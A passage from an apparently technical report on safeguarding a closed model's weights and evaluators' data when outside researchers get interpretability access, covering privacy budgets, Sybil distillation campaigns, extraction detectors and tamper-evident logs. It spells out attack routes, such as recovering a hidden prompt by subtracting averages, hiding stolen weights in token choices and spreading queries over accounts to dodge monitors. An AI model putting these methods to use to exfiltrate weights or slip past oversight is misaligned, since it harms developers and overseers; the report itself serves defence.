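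Privacy losses add up over the steps, so a probe trained in 100 steps on the full dataset needs ten times (the square root of 100) as much noise at each step as a single release would. At the earlier setting of ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise vector at each step is about 0.02C long with a million examples. With 2,000 examples it is 9.7C long, while the average gradient is at most C long. Some of the noise cancels out over the 100 steps, but the gradient also shrinks as the probe improves. The deception probe would probably be useless at this level of privacy.

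A probe made by subtracting one average activation from another needs privacy noise added only once, as in Goel and colleagues' private steering. They found that private steering lost less performance on larger models, testing Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. No one seems to have published a test of DP-SGD for training probes on a large language model's activations.

Searching for the best layer also uses up the privacy budget, because every accuracy the server returns comes from the same confidential prompts. It would have to add noise to all 80 accuracies as well.

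DP-SGD protects the person who supplied the prompts but does little to protect the model's developer. In the attack that predicts the logit for "Paris", every prompt gives information about the same column of *W*. Noise that hides any one of a million prompts would still let an attacker recover that column almost exactly.

### Have outsiders done this on a closed model?

There appears to be no published case since 2025 of outside researchers independently training a probe or a sparse dictionary on a closed model's activations. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party evaluations had only black-box access. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* noted that the secure auditing infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible. The enclave test used an open model, GLM-5.1. McCann-Sayles and Verma list capturing activations,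 steering, analysing which experts the model uses, and calculating gradients on inputs as functions of Pour Demain's design, but they don't list training.

The nearest case is a joint project by outside researchers and Anthropic. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain-English questions about activations, such as "Is this statement true?". They used three open models and one closed model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Four of the eleven authors worked at Anthropic and could have run the Claude part themselves, so the project doesn't show that a developer has let outsiders do this training on a closed model on their own.

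The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a trained add-on. To ask about an activation, the researcher adds it to a placeholder word in the prompt. The oracle was tested on open models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

An oracle would suit training in place because its add-on is of little use without the model and its answers are short. But Karvonen and colleagues also trained their oracles to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the point an activation came from. If a developer let one researcher question an oracle about activations from another evaluator's private test, the oracle might reproduce parts of the test.

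## Do query budgets hold when queries or accounts are combined?

Copying the matrix *W* by training probes on the model's own logits takes 100,000 training runs. If the developer allows each researcher 1,000 runs, one dishonest researcher gets 1% of *W*. A hundred researchers who work together get all of it, and so does one person with a hundred accounts. How well a budget works depends on what the developer counts and on whose queries it adds together.

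### What to count

A developer can limit the number of queries, the rate at which it answers them, the bytes it returns, or the privacy loss.

| Budget | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Requests answered | The size of each answer |
| Rate | Requests or bytes per hour or day | The total taken by someone patient |
| Bytes | The size of everything returned | Secrets that fit in a few bytes |
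| Privacy loss | How much the answers reveal about any one protected record | The weights, which aren't a record |

Suppose two researchers each have 1,000 queries. The first asks for three-digit scores and receives about 1.25 kB in total. The second asks for activations at every layer for 1,000-token prompts and receives 1.6 TB, more than the reference model's weights take up.

A rate limit slows an attacker but does not stop them. Even one query a minute allows more than half a million a year. The main benefit of the limit is to give the developer more time to notice something wrong.

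A byte budget is most effective against theft of a complete copy of the weights, because an attacker can't fit a terabyte of unpredictable numbers into a megabyte. (They might settle for a coarser copy with 4 bits per weight, which would halve the amount they need.) But no byte budget will stop someone from taking out a short string that gets past the model's safety training.

Ideally, the developer would count each query against the budget by how much information it reveals about the weights, but nobody can yet measure that for a large model. A byte budget combined with a rate limit is a reasonable substitute.

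### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose the server returns the mean activation over 100 prompts, m₁₀₀, and then the mean over 99 of them, m₉₉. The activation for the missing prompt is

a = 100 m₁₀₀ − 99 m₉₉.

Both answers are averages over many prompts, but together they give away a single one.

If the server rounds every entry to three decimals, each average is off by at most 0.0005. The attacker's formula magnifies those errors, so an entry of *a* can be off by up to 100 × 0.0005 + 99 × 0.0005 = 0.0995, or about 0.1. The typical error is closer to 0.04. If the entries mostly lie between −1 and 1, the attacker can still estimate the vector fairly well.

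The aggregate-only rule described earlier doesn't allow averages of single entries, but the same subtraction works on an average deception score. A minimum of 100 inputs doesn't prevent this, since an attacker can compare a group of 101 with a group of 100. If the attacker repeats the comparison with different prompts alongside the target, the rounding errors vary and partly cancel out. After 100 pairs, the typical error falls from 0.04 to about 0.004.

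This matters most when the target prompt belongs to someone else, such as another evaluator.

The developer could refuse any query whose prompts almost match those of an earlier query. That would stop the simple version, but not every version. Let A, B, C and D be four groups of 50 prompts, and let t be the target. If S stands for the sum of the scores, which is just the average times the number of prompts, then

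S(A, B, t) + S(C, D) − S(A, C) − S(B, D) = S(t).

No two of these queries share more than half their prompts. To detect the trick, the server would have to check combinations of past queries, including queries from different accounts, and the number of combinations soon becomes enormous.

### How many approximate answers are too many?

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a general limit on approximate answers in 2003. Suppose the server records whether the model passed each of an evaluator's 10,000 confidential questions. Researchers can't see these records, but they can pick any set of questions and ask how many the model passed. The server adds some error to each count.

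If there are n marks and the errors are always much smaller than √n, an attacker can reconstruct almost all of the marks by asking about roughly n(log n)² randomly chosen sets, using an ordinary amount of computing. Here √n is 100, and rounding each pass rate to three decimals changes a count by at most 5, so rounding wouldn't protect the marks. If an attacker could ask about every possible set, even errors equal to a small fraction of n would not protect them.

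The developer therefore has to add errors of around √n or larger, or limit the number of queries. For 10,000 marks, an error of √n is 100 marks, or one percentage point, which many studies could tolerate. However, the theorem covers counts over records and doesn't show how much noise would protect a model's weights.

A researcher can also reduce random noise by repeating a question and averaging the answers. If the server adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to each answer, the average of k answers has noise of only σ/√k. In the earlier example, the noise in a probe's accuracy on 2,000 statements falls from about 0.5 percentage points to about 0.05 after 100 repeats. The server can store its first answer and return it every time, but if the researcher leaves out one statement, the question is new and the server must either draw new noise or refuse to answer.

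### Adding up the privacy loss

A privacy budget deals with repetition by charging for every answer. Under the basic composition theorem, k answers that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are (kε, kδ)-differentially private together. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved the advanced composition theorem in 2010. It accepts a small extra chance of failure, δ′, and limits the total to

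ε_total = ε √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(exp(ε) − 1),

with a total δ of kδ + δ′. When ε is small, the first term is the larger one unless k is huge, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. Both theorems hold even if the researcher chooses each query after seeing the previous answers.

| ε per answer | Answers | Total ε, basic | Total ε, advanced (δ′ = 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|---|
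| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 56 |

In the last row, the advanced theorem gives a higher limit than the basic one. Both limits are valid, so the developer can use the lower.

With a total budget of ε = 1 and 0.01 used per answer, a researcher gets 100 answers under the basic theorem and about 400 under the advanced one. But using so little of the budget per answer makes each answer noisy. A probe's accuracy on 2,000 statements would have noise of about 24 percentage points, and reducing that to half a point would take nearly 100,000 statements.

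### One attacker, many accounts

All of these budgets depend on the developer knowing who is asking. Suppose each researcher may take out 10 MB a day. At that rate, copying the 1 TB reference model takes 100,000 days, or about 274 years. But if one party controls 1,000 accounts that look independent, known as Sybil accounts, it can copy the model in 100 days without any account exceeding its limit.

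Commercial AI services already face this problem on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes how three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude in total. MiniMax had over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

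That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. If the companies had spread their traffic evenly, a cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have blocked any of it.

The companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

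The later cases are larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, roughly 850 each. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

A strict daily limit would have made that campaign harder, but it would hardly have affected Moonshot. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. Spread evenly, that's fewer than six requests per account per day, so any limit low enough to stop it would also stop nearly every honest user.

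Some companies didn't need accounts. Anthropic found that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Something similar could happen with research data, even if every researcher is honest. If 100 groups each publish the activations behind their papers, anyone can download and combine them, and a per-researcher budget doesn't cover the total.

These figures come from Anthropic's own investigations, and the company uses them to argue for export controls on chips. But three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describe the same pattern in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, and add that the companies behind them spread their requests over several providers and platforms and switch automatically when one route is blocked. A developer that sells the same model through its own API and through cloud companies therefore needs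 one query budget across all of them, or a customer can use the full allowance on each.

All of these campaigns collected text, not activations or gradients. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who accessed the model's hidden reasoning by manipulating ordinary interactions with it, likewise without breaking encryption or entering a database. An attacker who wanted activations from a research service could also use only permitted queries.

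### How the companies responded

After the February cases, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts and began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. A scheme for outside researchers is also an attractive route because it offers more access than the public gets.

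By September, Anthropic was trying to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI similarly removes whole networks of accounts at once and has banned thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week.

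Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. If the same cut applied to each account, distillers would need 10 to 100 times as many accounts to collect as much as before.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning. Since late September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by any safeguard that wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning, so an attacker can't collect reasoning in one organisation's account and decode it in another's.

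Anthropic also now shows users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. 许 reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The summaries were clearly less useful for training, but still useful enough to be worth stealing. Anthropic limits both the number of exchanges and what each one contains, and these limits address different parts of the problem.

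The defences were expensive for Anthropic, which turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. A research service would have less revenue to lose, but strict automatic limits could also block researchers who study how models protect their reasoning.

### Whose budget is it?

The simplest approach is to give each person a query budget. This is fair and lets researchers plan their work, but an attacker can extract more information with each fake account.

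A per-institution budget is harder to get around by registering repeatedly, because faking a university takes more work than creating an email address. Companies are easier to set up, and Anthropic found that MiniMax had built its own proxy service behind a shell company with no obvious links to its parent. An institutional budget also puts large universities at a disadvantage. If a university with 40 interpretability researchers and an evaluation start-up with four both get 100 MB a day, that is 2.5 MB per researcher at the university and 25 MB at the start-up.

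A global budget limits the total released to all users combined, so extra accounts don't increase it. To make copying the reference model take at least ten years, the developer could release at most about 274 MB a day. Split equally among 1,000 researchers, that's 274 kB each a day, enough for 13 raw activation vectors or 34 patching maps.

If the developer doesn't divide a global budget in advance, early users can exhaust it. A doctoral student could use up the year's queries by February on a badly planned experiment, leaving none for a government institute that needs to test a new model in March. Someone could also deliberately use up the budget to prevent others from examining the model. A developer can reduce these risks by reserving part of the budget for urgent evaluations and releasing the rest in stages.

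### Budgets for people who might collude

*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) describes a database system designed for this situation. The system keeps a table with a row for each analyst and a column for each "view", a stored summary of the data that can answer many questions. Each cell records how much privacy loss that analyst has caused on that view. The administrator sets a maximum for every row, every column and the whole table, and the system rejects any query that would exceed one.

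Each analyst has a privilege level from 1 to 10, and budgets can be set in proportion to that level. When they are, an outside analyst with low privileges can't use up a trusted analyst's budget by asking first.

Collusion is a harder problem. If ten analysts each have a budget of ε = 0.5 and all share their answers, the total privacy loss is between 0.5, the largest individual loss, and 5, the sum of all ten. If the system adds independent noise for each analyst, they can average it away by all asking the same question, just as one analyst could by repeating it.

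Zhang and He avoid this by making the analysts' noise overlap. Their system creates and stores one noisy version of the view, then gives each analyst a copy with more noise added. Suppose the true accuracy of a probe is 94.0% and the shared noisy version is 93.6%. Three analysts might receive 93.9%, 93.1% and 93.8%. If they average their answers, they get the shared value of 93.6%, not the true one. However many analysts combine their answers, the privacy loss can't exceed the budget spent on the shared version.

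The method also saves budget when two analysts ask similar questions, because the system can answer both from the same view. That would help two evaluators who want the same statistic about the same confidential test. It would be less useful for exploratory interpretability work, because every researcher brings new prompts, layers and edits, so few questions would share a view.

To protect the weights, developers could use the same table to track bytes taken instead of privacy loss, with a row for each researcher and a column for each part of the model. In the reference model, *W* contains 1 billion weights and takes up 1 GB. If the developer capped the total that all researchers together could take from the last layer and the logits at 100 MB, the researchers could copy at most a tenth of *W* at full precision, even if they all colluded.

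### Vetted researchers are harder to multiply

Anyone with an email address and a payment card can open an ordinary API account, and thieves can buy or steal both in bulk. An approved researcher has a name, an employer, a publication record and usually a contract. A thief could convincingly invent one such person, but could not realistically invent 1,000.

A vetted programme is also small. If it had 50 researchers with 10 MB a day each, and all of them colluded, they would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to extract 1 TB. Five colluding researchers would need almost 55 years. With so few people, individual budgets already add up to a tolerable global limit, and nobody can use up anyone else's share.

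Some evidence suggests that restricting access to known organisations keeps distillers out. Every attack in the September report targeted generally available models, and Anthropic hadn't observed any attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. However, distillers may have preferred easier targets, and Anthropic could have missed an attempt.

Vetting does little against a single researcher who wants something small, or against a thief who steals an approved researcher's login. A budget at least limits how much either can take. Hurel and colleagues list time-bound access and least privilege (no more access than the task needs) among the principles behind their controls. Applied to budgets, these principles mean that an allowance should belong to a project and expire with it. Otherwise, someone who steals a researcher's login after a project ends could use whatever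 allowance is left.

### Limiting everything that leaves the building

Some developers also limit outgoing data to protect the weights from hackers. In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 protections, it announced preliminary limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold its weights. The weights are so large that a thief would have to send an unusual amount of data, giving the security team a chance to detect and block the transfer. These limits don't depend on account identity, so Sybil accounts can't get around them.

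Their weakness is that a popular model also sends out a lot of legitimate data. If customers receive 1 trillion tokens a day and each token can hold up to 17 bits, the answers could hold about 2.1 TB a day. An intruder who controlled the servers and could hide weights in the model's choice of words might, in principle, send out the whole reference model in half a day without exceeding normal traffic.

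Later in 2025, Roy Rinberg, Adam Karvonen and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers for hidden data. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed that the developer can record. A second, trusted machine can rerun the model with the same prompt and seed and check that it would have picked the same tokens, allowing for tiny numerical differences between machines. If an intruder has changed the tokens to hide data, most of the changes show up. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, so a theft that would have taken six months would take a century. The false alarm rate was 0.01%.

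This check works less well for research results. Rerunning an approved script on a second machine would reveal whether an intruder had altered the output. But if the script encodes secrets in the third digit of a score, both runs will produce the same output and the check will miss them. The developer should therefore send research results through a separate channel with its own cap. For 50 researchers at 10 MB each per day, that cap would be 500 MB a day, a tiny fraction of what customers receive.

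### What researchers can't do on a budget

A byte budget mostly affects researchers who want to take raw data home.

| Study | Data returned | Time at 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, 4,000 effects | 8 kB | 1,250 maps a day |
| Raw activations for the deception probe, one layer | 40 MB | 4 days |
| Activations at all layers for one 1,000-token prompt | 1.6 GB | 160 days |
| Sparse dictionary with 1 million features | 40 GB | 11 years |

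Researchers who analyse data on the server would rarely notice a limit of 10 MB a day. But the limit would make it impractical to download a dictionary or to search the activations at every layer for patterns nobody has thought of yet.

A limit on the number of queries can slow studies that return very little data. Averaging a patching map over 100 pairs of prompts takes 400,000 runs of the model. If the developer counts each run as a query, a researcher allowed 1,000 a day would need more than a year to get an 8 kB result. The developer should instead count only requests that return something, and charge separately for computing time. This would still restrict automated searches for inputs that make a model fail, because each step depends on the previous answer and a search can take hundreds of steps. The developer could run the whole search on the server and return only a success rate,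 but researchers would not see which inputs made the model fail.

Tight budgets can also lower the quality of the research they still allow. Researchers who are running short of queries will be tempted to skip control experiments, such as training a probe on shuffled labels or comparing it with a text-only classifier. Replication also becomes harder, since a second team has to use its own queries to confirm what the first team found. The developer could leave repeats of an identical query out of the budget, because an answer it has already released reveals nothing new to the people who have it. Controls produce new answers, but an accuracy score takes only about 10 bits, so exempting a few dozen of them would add almost nothing to the risk of losing the weights.

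Daily limits suit short evaluations poorly. An outside evaluator who has five working days with a new model and a limit of 10 MB a day can receive 50 MB in total, but can't use Thursday's share on Monday to find out which layer to study. A single allowance of 50 MB for the whole project would release the same amount of data and let the evaluator explore first. The developer would lose the warning time that a daily limit provides, but a thief could still take at most 0.005% of the model.

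## Can attempts at extraction be recognised in the logs?

A budget limits how much a researcher can take. To detect whether someone is using their allowance to steal, the developer also needs a log of who requested what and what they received. Software can search the log for suspicious patterns, and investigators can consult it after a leak. But researchers want to keep some of the most useful entries private from the developer.

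### What to record

For the deception probe, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Researcher, institution, project, hardware login key |
| When | Start and end of the run |
| Code | Hash of the script, versions of all packages |
| Model | Hash of the weights |
| Inputs | 2,000 statements |
| Read | Last token at layer 40, 2,000 vectors, 40 MB |
| Written to the model | Nothing |
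| Returned | One accuracy, 10 bits, no error messages |
| Approvals | Who signed the code, and any exceptions they granted |

The developer should record the data read separately from the data returned. This script read 40 MB of activations and released 10 bits, as a legitimate probe should. The log should also include refused and crashed requests, because an attacker will probably fail a few times before succeeding.

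Keeping a copy of every answer is riskier. If 500 researchers each take 10 MB a day, the archive grows by 5 GB a day and reaches the size of the 1 TB reference model in 200 days. An intruder who stole it would get everyone's answers at once, regardless of each researcher's data budget. The developer could instead store only a hash of each answer and rerun the script if it needs the answer later.

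US security agencies and their international partners published guidance on AI data security in 2025. According to JD Supra's summary, *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance*, operators should log all data access and model inference, restrict access by role and make the logs impossible to alter. In a research service, the security team might see every log entry, each researcher only their own, and the people who train the model none.

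### Making changes visible

The developer normally runs the log, so a researcher accused of theft may ask whether anyone has edited it. A hash chain makes edits visible. The system stores a hash with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

If someone edits entry 700 to add a layer the researcher never read, h₇₀₀ changes, and so does every hash after it. But whoever runs the log could recalculate all the later hashes. The system should therefore send the latest hash to outsiders, such as all the researchers, every night. A rewritten log would no longer match that hash, which is only about 32 bytes long.

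KNOX, the system for monitoring AI agents described earlier, combines such a chain with a hardware signature. But Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks that need physical access to the machine, and a developer has physical access to its own servers, so nightly copies would still be useful.

A hash chain can't reveal a request that nobody logged. To prevent such gaps, the component that releases results should log each request first and give the researcher a receipt containing the log entry's hash. If the entry later disappears, the researcher can use the receipt to prove that it existed.

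### Testing one user's queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019), the best-known early detector, measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier query that got the same label. An honest client's distances should roughly follow a bell curve. Many attackers make new inputs by changing old ones in fixed steps, so their distances cluster at a few values. After 100 queries, the detector starts testing whether the distances fit a bell curve.

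On two image classifiers, the detector caught most attacks after 120 to 5,560 queries, with no false alarms. It missed one attack on the road-sign classifier. With a stricter threshold, it caught that attack too, but raised many false alarms when an honest client sent photos of the same sign taken from an approaching car. Interpretability researchers also send sets of nearly identical inputs, such as the paired prompts about the Louvre and the Colosseum.

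According to *D-ADD* (2025), the method also misses attackers who copy a classifier using ordinary images. It transfers badly to language models. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied the original design to text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

Their own detector ignores the order of the queries and compares whole batches. It turns each query into a vector that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the queries are within and between two batches, A and B:

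difference = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If both batches come from the same kind of user, the three averages are about equal, so the difference is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when a new batch differs from past honest traffic more than honest batches usually differ from each other.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, in batches of 1,500. It flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the queries were attacks, and 59.0% of those in which 5% were. The method needs a lot of traffic. In a test on five of the pairings, with batches of only 100 queries, it caught just 1.2% of batches in which 5% of the queries were attacks.

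The detector also needs a clean history to compare against. When 5% of the supposedly honest history came from attackers, it flagged 62.7% of honest batches. In a programme of 20 researchers who send equal amounts of traffic, one attacker present from the start would supply 5% of the history.

### Estimating what a user has learned

The 2018 monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues, described earlier, estimates how well each user could imitate the model. Juuti and colleagues point out that nobody had measured its false alarm rate, which might be high because honest clients can also explore much of the input space.

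For access to internals, the developer could check more directly by running published extraction attacks on everything a researcher has received and comparing the results with the true weights to count how many were recovered. For *W*, the matrix that turns final activations into logits, it could count the independent pairs of activations and logits the researcher has received, up to the 10,000 needed to solve for the matrix.

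This would measure what a researcher could do with the answers, not whether they mean to do it, so it is a better reason to stop releasing a certain kind of data than to accuse anyone. It would also miss any attack the developer doesn't know about.

### Comparing users

A thief who spreads queries over several accounts can keep each account below the alarm threshold. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a monitor that summarises the topics each account asks about in a week and looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift in the same direction. To test it, Khilar added 50 colluding accounts to real chatbot conversations. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, variants of the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

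A shared topic is weak evidence of theft. In earlier tests, one version of the monitor flagged groups that were only running a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged real distillation. Ten students repeating the same published experiment would probably look just as suspicious. Khilar also found no usable detector when colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or less, or up to 12 people in a programme of 500 researchers.

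Timing can also link accounts, because a program that distributes work over many accounts leaves a pattern in when requests start and finish. The detector in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) starts from the 20% of a group's accounts that another alarm has already identified, and ranks all other accounts by how likely they are to belong to the group. For several common ways of distributing the work, it reached AUROC scores of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes.

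This would help most against distillation campaigns like the three that Anthropic reported in February, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. But a legitimate company or university lab that shares one queue of jobs among its accounts would produce the same pattern. Khilar notes that timing shows that accounts share machinery, but not why they share it.

### Interpretability looks like extraction

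These detectors were built for classifiers and chatbots, and they work from the inputs, outputs or timing of ordinary queries. None of them uses information about which layers a request reads or what it writes to them. Adding that information wouldn't easily separate thieves from researchers, because both have reason to read a lot of the model over a wide range of inputs.

Legitimate research can look like extraction in the logs. Training a sparse dictionary, for example, means reading a whole layer over billions of tokens of varied text, and a patching study may write to every layer of an 80-layer model. Researchers use random inputs as a baseline, and a thief may prefer them because they produce activations that overlap less than those from ordinary text. A state-backed thief could also run a real research project and publish the results.

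The log is more useful for spotting combinations of scripts that a code reviewer would miss. Suppose a researcher reads the inputs to a matrix multiplication on Monday and its outputs on Thursday, using the same 10,000 prompts. Each script looks harmless, but together their results are enough to solve for the matrix. Few legitimate projects need both, so the developer could search the log for such pairs, including pairs split between two researchers.

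It could also compare each request with the approved project plan. For example, a project studying deception at layer 40 has no obvious need for the logits of random text. This check would work well for final experiments but badly for exploration, where researchers often change their plans.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose a programme has 500 researchers, one of whom is extracting the model. Each month, a detector has a 90% chance of flagging that researcher and a 1% chance of flagging each of the other 499. On average, it will raise 0.9 true alarms and about 5 false ones a month, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

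| Thief caught | Honest researchers flagged | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5.0 | 15% |
| 100% | 1% | 5.0 | 17% |
| 59% | 0.3% | 1.5 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 64% |

Catching every attacker would barely help, because almost all the errors are false alarms about the 499 honest people. Reducing false alarms helps much more. The third row uses the rates that Liu and colleagues found when attack queries made up 5% of a batch, although their detector would probably do worse on interpretability queries.

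The example also assumes that the programme contains a thief. If the chance of that is 10%, the share of correct alarms in the first row falls from 15% to under 2%.

If false alarms were random, about 57 of the 499 honest researchers would be flagged at least once over a year. The alarms probably wouldn't be random, because the same few people with unusual methods might set off the detector month after month.

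Even a low false positive rate per request can produce frequent false alarms for researchers who send many requests. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier for blocking attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a false positive rate below 0.1%. If a research service had a rate of exactly 0.1%, and errors were independent, a researcher who sent 1,000 honest requests in a month would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm that month.

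A second test would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were completely independent, 94% of the researchers flagged by both would be thieves. In practice, an honest researcher's unusual experiment will often set off both tests.

The detector can still be useful, because six alarms a month is few enough for someone to read the scripts and phone the researchers. But since 85% of the alarms are false, an alarm shouldn't automatically close an account, especially in the last week of an evaluation.

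### Prevention, deterrence and proof

A log can help prevent a slow theft. At 10 MB a day, a thief takes 300 MB in a month, or 0.03% of the reference model. If the detector had an independent 90% chance of catching them each month, it would have a 99.9% chance of catching them within three months, before they had 0.1% of the weights. The real chance of detection would be lower, because a thief who escapes once will probably escape again for the same reason. A log is less useful against the theft of a short string that gets past the model's safety training, because the string could leave in the first answer.

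Logging may also deter people who have a career to lose. It will deter someone using a stolen login much less, because their requests will be logged under the owner's name. The hardware key and the time of each request could help the owner show that someone else was responsible.

Logs can also help to prove a theft afterwards. If a rival releases a similar model, the log shows who received which data, but not that the rival used it. To test for that, the developer could plant a marker in its model's answers and look for traces of it in the rival's model. Some markers are "radioactive", meaning that a model trained on marked text inherits a detectable bias in its choice of words. *TextSeal* (2026) tests for this bias by calculating how likely it would be to arise by chance. Marked text was about as good for training as unmarked text, so the marker doesn't prevent copying.

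Only part of the data needs to carry the marker. *Watermark Basins* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment that detected training on a dataset in which 1% of the data was marked. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) put a secret trigger in 10% of a model's reasoning texts, and the trigger was still detectable in the copy after three kinds of attempt to remove it. How much of a marker survives can vary a lot, though. In *Asking Back* (2026), the markers were conversational habits, and their relative fidelity in the copies ranged from 45% for Qwen models to 89% for Gemma models.

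These markers were made for text. The closest case to summary-only outputs is *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), in which a student model learned only from another model's numerical scores. The student still picked up a planted habit in how it solved problems and presented its answers.

A developer could in principle give each researcher a different marker to trace a copy back to one account. But if it tests a suspected copy for 500 markers and accepts a 1% chance of a false match on each, it should expect about five false matches. To keep the overall chance of a false accusation at 1%, it would have to reduce the chance of a false match on each marker to about 0.002%.

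The developer also has to be able to test the copy, which it can't do if a government keeps the model secret. Distillers may look for the markers. According to the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect defensive measures.

A more basic problem with planted markers is that they falsify the data researchers study. If a developer marks a model's deception scores by shifting them slightly, a researcher might notice the pattern and publish it as a finding about the model.

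### What logging costs researchers

A full log gives the developer a copy of every test question. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain that evaluators need to prevent this because the developer could train its model on the questions, even by accident, and because questions about cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, not the fully held-out ones, because the questions had to pass through OpenAI's servers.

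Bucknall and colleagues say that evaluators may need to hide their methods and metrics as well as their questions, since a developer that knows how they score a model can train it to do well on that measure. A log of the code evaluators run and the layers they access would reveal much about their methods and metrics, even without the prompts.

The developer would also see findings before anyone else. If a researcher's probe shows that the model recognises when it is being tested, the developer could prepare a rebuttal or change the model before the paper comes out. An early fix helps users, but the public may never learn what was wrong.

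Researchers may also avoid critical work if the company they are criticising can read every failed attempt and decide whether to renew their access. False alarms make this worse because, with five honest researchers flagged every month, a developer that wanted to remove a critic might soon have an excuse.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. They argue that current ways of giving access do too little to protect evaluators.

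### Who should hold the log?

An independent organisation could keep the log, run the detectors and tell the developer only about alarms it had investigated. The developer would no longer see researchers' work early or decide alone whom to suspect. But the organisation would hold both sides' secrets, which would make it a target for thieves. A government institute that also evaluates models would be an awkward choice, because it would have access to other evaluators' tests.

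Another option is to seal the log until there is an incident. The system would encrypt each entry and split the key into three parts, held by the developer, the researcher's institution and an independent body. Any two parts would open the entry. The developer couldn't read it alone, and a researcher couldn't block an investigation that the independent body supported.

Nobody can search a completely sealed log for suspicious patterns, so it would provide proof of what happened but wouldn't alert anyone to an extraction attempt. A compromise would be to seal the code, prompts and results but let the developer read the researcher's identity, the layers accessed and the amount of data returned. The developer could then still enforce budgets and notice large downloads, but it couldn't use detectors that rely on the contents of prompts.

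A developer that cannot read researchers' prompts could still check whether two requests used the same ones by comparing hashes. Ordinary hashes would make the prompts too easy to guess, because the developer could hash every question in a public dataset and look for matches. To prevent this, the enclave that hides the prompts could add a secret random string to them before hashing. If each researcher had a different string, the developer could match a researcher's prompts from different days without reading them, but it would miss two researchers who split the work between them. If all researchers shared one string, the developer could detect this too, but it could also test guesses about their prompts by submitting its own queries and comparing the hashes.

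The parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as an incident. Finding the model's weights on an unauthorised server clearly should count. An alarm from a detector that is usually wrong should not be enough on its own, and neither should a paper that embarrasses the developer.

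## Which safeguards have real access pilots used?

Developers and outside researchers have tried several of these safeguards in real projects, though usually with little at stake. One of the first large language models shared in full with outside researchers had almost no technical protection.

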